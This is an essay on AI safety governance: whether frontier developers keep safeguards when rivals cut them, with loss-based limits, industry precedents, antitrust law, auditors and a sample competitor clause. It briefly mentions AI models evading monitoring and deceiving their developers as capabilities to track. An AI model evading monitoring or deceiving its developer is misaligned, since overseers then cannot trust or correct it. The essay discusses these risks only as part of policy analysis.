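A limit of this kind would not require anyone to guess which dangerous skills to test for. But companies' figures aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second seems to have already reached Pachocki's danger zone. Measuring the loss per character would solve this, and people at OpenAI replied that the adjustment was not hard.

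Other problems are harder to fix. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 that loss does not reflect what a model learns later, through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

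Kaplan also warned that a developer could make its loss look worse without making the model much weaker. And if a pact limited only pretraining, companies would do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

Each company now measures its loss on its own private code. An outside evaluator could test every company's models on the same secret text, but The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI's essay named no outside verifier. The companies had announced no agreed limit by early December.

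The proposal did produce one clear case of reciprocity. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would show competitors where it stood. Twelve days later Kaplan published Anthropic's losses, "responding in kind". Still, a company gives up much less by publishing a graph than by pausing.

### Penalties aimed at the offender

If evaluators can show that Lab B broke its promise, others can penalize it financially without lowering their own safeguards. Suppose Lab B gains $200 million by releasing its model four months early, without the filters it promised. Its business customers spend $1 billion a year, and a third of that spending stops until Lab B restores the filters. If that takes a year, Lab B loses about $330 million, more than it gained from the early release. This penalty also doesn't put a second unfiltered model on the market, and Lab B can end it by keeping its promise.

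A company whose lapse becomes public can lose recruits as well as customers. Amodei tells people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and it concerns good practices. But candidates could just as easily cite a broken promise.

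A developer can't assume that large customers, including governments, will use their buying power to support a safety norm. The Pentagon, for example, penalized Anthropic for keeping its limits.

Other developers could also exclude Lab B from shared programs. But the public would be less safe if developers stopped warning Lab B about new ways to attack AI models, so they would do better to deny it commercial benefits, such as the use of an industry safety label.

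### What happened in chemicals and nuclear power

Two American industries tried to raise their own safety standards after a disaster, but only one put real pressure on companies that fell behind.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care program in 1988, four years after gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members had to adopt codes of practice on pollution, accidents and other dangers. But they reported on their own progress, and in the program's first decade the association expelled no members for failing to comply.

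*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other chemical companies, using data on about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. Members did not reduce their pollution any faster than the others, and may have reduced it more slowly. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. A careless member could benefit from the program's reputation while leaving the other members to maintain it.

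Responsible Care seems to have worked better against accidents than against air pollution. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that the program made accidents 69 percent less likely. One possible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while air pollution mostly harms other people. AI developers might likewise protect their model weights from theft without any threat of punishment, because a theft would hurt them too. Filters that stop a model from helping someone build weapons mostly protect people outside the company, so promises to keep those filters probably need stronger enforcement.

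The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO sends teams to inspect each plant and grades it from 1 to 5. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes how the utilities' chief executives learned one another's grades at a private annual meeting. A bad grade embarrassed an executive in front of the only people who fully understood it, and could raise the plant's insurance premiums.

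INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then complained directly to the utility's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

Automatic emergency shutdowns across the industry fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. INPO wasn't solely responsible for the drop, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. At Peach Bottom, INPO got the changes it wanted only after the government had closed the plant.

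Unlike AI developers, most of the utilities served separate regions, so they lost no customers to each other when they shared safety methods or closed a plant for repairs. They also knew that one bad accident could turn the public against all of them, and AI developers have some reason to fear the same. Amodei has urged every frontier developer to act as if OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had been its own. But so far, frontier developers have no industry body that inspects and grades them as INPO does the utilities.

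### Promises that wait for rivals

A developer that is afraid to act alone can make a promise that takes effect only when enough rivals have joined, so it loses nothing if they refuse. The number of rivals required also determines whether the pact can survive a breach.

Suppose five developers own 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. If their pact requires all five, even the smallest can block it or end it by leaving. If it requires 70 percent, it survives the departure of any one member. Once the largest has left, the others own exactly 70 percent, so each knows the pact would end if it left too. That could make them more likely to stay. In Falk and Szech's experiment with mice, participants who believed their choice was decisive almost never took the money.

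Some treaties work in a similar way. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took effect in 2005 without the United States, because the developed countries that ratified it had to account for only 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has still not taken effect, because all 44 countries it names must ratify it first.

A lower membership threshold makes a pact easier to start but leaves its members exposed to rivals outside it. It also doesn't make members comply. Canada was far from meeting its Kyoto Protocol target when it announced its withdrawal in 2011, and it faced no penalty. A company can also try to improve its reputation by promising to join a pact if its rivals do, knowing that they never will.

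In effect, a single careless rival cancels Anthropic's 2026 promise to match careful competitors. Requiring only 70 percent of rivals to be careful would make the promise more durable, but Anthropic would then have to accept that one of the others might overtake it. No group of frontier developers has announced a joint pause of this kind.

### Antitrust law

In the United States, a joint pause could be illegal. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a court could regard a joint pause as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. A company that pauses without an agreement doesn't have this problem.

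The legal uncertainty alone may discourage cooperation. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only public ones, and Felstead suggests they may have done so because they feared regulators. Existing protections for joint research don't cover agreements that restrict output, and in December 2024 the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

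The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, would help by letting companies agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI to reduce certain serious risks. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI that dangerously improves itself.

The companies would first have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. If sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. Even then, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the agreement by showing that it would probably increase overall risk, for example by giving a careless rival the lead.

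Companies could use safety as cover for a cartel. If three developers jointly delay a cheaper model, they can keep charging more for their existing ones. The bill would keep their notices to the Justice Department secret, so customers might never learn about the agreement.

The bill would also do little to allow joint penalties. Its exemption for sharing information does not permit boycotts, and a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) lists boycotts among the practices that would stay illegal. Developers could therefore agree to slow down together, but they might break the law by agreeing not to do business with Lab B. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, had recorded no votes on the bill by late August.

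### Outside auditors

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have promised to hire auditors under the White House Accord of September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). By December 31, each must hire its auditor and set up an internal team to monitor safety. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

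Before anyone outside noticed, an auditor might discover that Lab B had dropped its filters. But Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord is voluntary and companies face no penalties for missing its deadlines. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

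Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai has a financial interest in the answer, since Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, but the question is a good one because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

An experiment in India shows how much it can matter who chooses, pays and checks auditors. The state of Gujarat required industrial plants to get pollution audits, but the plants chose and paid the auditors, who often reported false readings just below the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that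 a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

The White House could adopt the same arrangement for AI. But auditors can measure smoke more reliably than they can judge whether a model might deceive its developer, and there may be too few good AI auditors to assign at random. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

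### Staff who report breaches

Employees may know about a broken promise long before an auditor does. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent.

Reporting fraud was risky for employees. In 82 percent of the cases where their names became known, they lost their jobs, left under pressure or ended up with different responsibilities. Financial rewards seemed to encourage reporting. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

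California's SB 53 protects some safety staff against retaliation and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law doesn't cover every engineer who might notice a missing filter, and it offers no reward for reporting one. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect a wider group.

Companies can reasonably worry that an employee will misunderstand a technical decision or reveal secrets to competitors. Confidential reports to a regulator reduce both risks, because the regulator can investigate before accusing anyone. But the regulator needs enough expertise to recognize a real breach and the legal power to act on it.

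### A legal minimum and the advantage it gives incumbents

A law can require the same safety minimum of every developer. Lab A then no longer has to choose between its safeguards and its market share, unless Lab B breaks the law too. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a minimum that would go beyond the laws in California and New York. It would require developers to publish regular risk reports and work with at least one qualified independent evaluator.

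A bill before Congress would use auditors licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and impose a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Critics in the industry fear the bill could expose their trade secrets.

A legal minimum also depends on the agency that enforces it. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, which would happen often if the agency had too few staff.

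Critics also object that such rules favor large, established companies. A $10 million annual audit would take 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 percent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. European privacy law seems to have had a similar effect. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent soon after the law took effect in 2018, while concentration among the suppliers rose by 17 percent.

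Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as SB 53 mostly does, but a small company with a dangerous model could then be the careless rival that other developers cite to excuse their own lapses.

Shared limits on capabilities raise a bigger concern, because they could protect whoever is ahead when the limits begin. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the danger of a race to the bottom, but opposes letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This concern is a good reason not to let the leading companies choose the limits, but it is a weaker argument against a minimum standard that a legislature sets for only the most dangerous models.

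### A better competitor clause for Lab A

Until such a law exists, Lab A has to decide what its own framework will say about careless rivals. It could leave competitors out entirely. Sam Altman said at a conference in 2026 that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, as Stanciuc reports, though OpenAI's 2025 framework has a clause that does so. But a company with no exceptions may come under so much pressure that it abandons the whole commitment. A narrow exception might prevent that, for example:

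Under this clause, Lab A may relax a safeguard only if a competitor has released an equally capable model without an equivalent safeguard. A forecast is not enough. An independent assessor must confirm this first and publish its reasons, and Lab A may not choose the assessor or set its fee. If the assessor cannot establish the facts, Lab A keeps the safeguard. Lab A may relax only the safeguard that the competitor's model has made redundant. The assessor must also find that total risk, including the effect of other developers' relaxations, will stay within 5 percent of its level when Lab A adopted this clause. The relaxation ends after 90 days, or 14 days after the competitor restores its safeguard, whichever comes first, and a renewal requires a new confirmation. Whatever competitors do, Lab A will keep its filters against biological and chemical weapons, monitor AI agents that do its research,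 and publish a safety report by the day of each release. Lab A will give twelve months' public notice before it weakens this clause.

The fixed baseline in the third paragraph guards against a gradual rise in risk. Without the last paragraph, Lab A's board could escape the clause by rewriting it.

In the biological weapons filter example, this clause gives Lab A no relief. If four months of sales are worth $200 million, Lab A loses that much while Lab B sells an unfiltered model. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's 2024 clause would both have been more lenient.

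The clause could help if Lab B published the weights of an equally capable model. Suppose Lab A wants to drop a $5 million-a-month control against theft of its own weights. If the assessor takes six weeks, Lab A spends another $7.5 million before it gets permission. It then saves $15 million, minus the assessor's fee, over the next 90 days, after which it must apply again.

Lab A would also have to show the assessor confidential test results, and it could lose the exception if Lab B refused to cooperate. Investors may dislike both conditions. Lab B might be more willing to break the norm if it knew that Lab A would not match its lapse, though the threat of matching is a weak deterrent.

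The notice period could be the most burdensome part. Leading developers release several models a year, so Lab A might have to apply a clause it already regretted to three or four models before the period ended. But if the period were much shorter, its board could remove the floor as soon as a careless rival made keeping it a competitive disadvantage.
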